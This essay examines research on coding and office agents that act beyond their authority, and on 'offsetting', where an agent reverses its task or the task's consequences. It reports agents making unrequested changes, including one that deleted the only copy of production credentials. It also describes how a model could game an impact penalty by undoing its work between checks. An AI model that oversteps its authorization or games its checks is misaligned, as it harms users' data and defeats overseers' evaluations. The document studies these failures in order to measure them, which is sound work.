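In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each request, identical except that one included a "Scope of consent" passage stating what the agent was authorized to do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, never exceeded its authority in the paired scenarios with the passage, but did so in 17.1% of them without it. The full benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs across four coding agents. Removing the passage raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points for every underlying model they compared across agents. In one scenario, Claude Code was supposed to tidy a folder and also deleted the only copy of a set of production credentials.

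Rates of out-of-scope behavior depend heavily on how researchers choose the tasks. *SNARE* (2026) reports it in 19.51% of 10,000 runs, but its software was designed to favor scenarios that tended to trigger it. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) examined tasks that only asked for information, and found unrequested changes in 9 of 465 for one kind of agent and 2 of 466 for another.

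### Would these evaluations detect a reversal?

An agent that completed an office task and then reversed it would fail the goal check, because the researchers apply the check after replaying all its changes. If it canceled a meeting and then recreated it, the new meeting would also count as unauthorized. If it moved a meeting and then moved it back, the authorization check might find nothing wrong, since it records which fields changed and both moves change the time. *Task Success Is Not Enough* describes five kinds of failure, but reversals aren't among them.

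Chen and colleagues test only the final state of the computer, so they would count a reversed task as a failure but couldn't distinguish it from one the agent never completed. If an agent emptied a file and later restored it, they would count the run as safe. This suits a benchmark of lasting harm, but studying offsetting would require a record of what the agent did along the way.

The agents also had no evident reason to restore anything. The office prompt includes instructions to complete the request and to ask a question if it is ambiguous, but none to leave everything else unchanged. Chen and colleagues keep their tests hidden from the agent. The passage used by Qu and colleagues limits what an agent may do, so the agent has no reason to reverse something it was allowed to do.

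In a follow-up on 115 of the office tasks, the researchers told three models to ask before contacting anyone outside the organization or changing anything the user hadn't named. Unauthorized changes fell by 52 to 71%, but the share of runs that achieved the goal also fell, by 13 to 17 percentage points. A heavier impact penalty can also make an agent less likely to achieve its goal. But the instruction to ask first should also discourage some offsetting, because an agent would have to ask before emailing a customer to retract an earlier message.

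### When the limit is in words

A numerical impact penalty can add up for as long as a change lasts, and training favors whatever behavior lowers the total. The penalty also applies to the requested result unless the designer exempts it. An instruction in a prompt has no running total or fixed weight against the task, and the model interprets it together with the request. If a user writes "change nothing else", the word "else" exempts the requested result.

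The wording of an instruction still matters. Suppose a user asks an agent to close a support ticket, which automatically lowers the number of open tickets on a manager's dashboard. Adding "Do not edit anything else" would forbid the actions that most kinds of offsetting require. "Make sure everything else ends up as it was" describes a result that may require further action, and an agent that took it literally might reset the number by hand or open a dummy ticket. Most people would understand that the number should fall, but researchers would have to test whether a given model does.

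Training can also reintroduce a numerical penalty. Suppose a developer rewards a model for passing a task test when it reports success, then later subtracts reward for every difference between the computer's final state and a copy saved before the task. The model can gain reward by undoing the task between the two checks. If the developer runs both checks at the end, undoing the task loses the reward for completing it, but the model can still gain by canceling the task's consequences. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* recommends that evaluations check that agents made no unrequested changes. Developers who used such checks in training would need to exempt changes that follow from the task.

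### What would count as evidence

An experiment on offsetting would have to let the agent keep acting after it finishes its task, for example by giving it 20 more steps after it closes the ticket. The experimenters would give some agents no limit, tell others not to edit anything else, and tell the rest to make sure everything else ends up as it was. If the last group reopened the ticket, reset the number or created dummy tickets much more often than the others, that would be good evidence of offsetting.

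The experimenters would need a complete log of changes from the computer itself, because an agent's own account would not be enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviews 207 reported incidents and exploits and concludes that agents can't reliably recognize what their commands do to files.

An agent might also reopen a ticket because it thinks it closed the wrong one. To check, the experimenters could apply Ward and colleagues' intention test by arranging for a new ticket to arrive, which would return the number of open tickets to its old value. If the agent then stopped reopening tickets or creating dummy ones, it had probably been doing so to restore the number.

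Detecting offsetting would also require many runs. In the office evaluation, each model attempted each of the 201 tasks once. Even if every task gave an agent an opportunity to offset, a model that offset once in a thousand runs would have about an 82% chance of never doing so in 201 runs.
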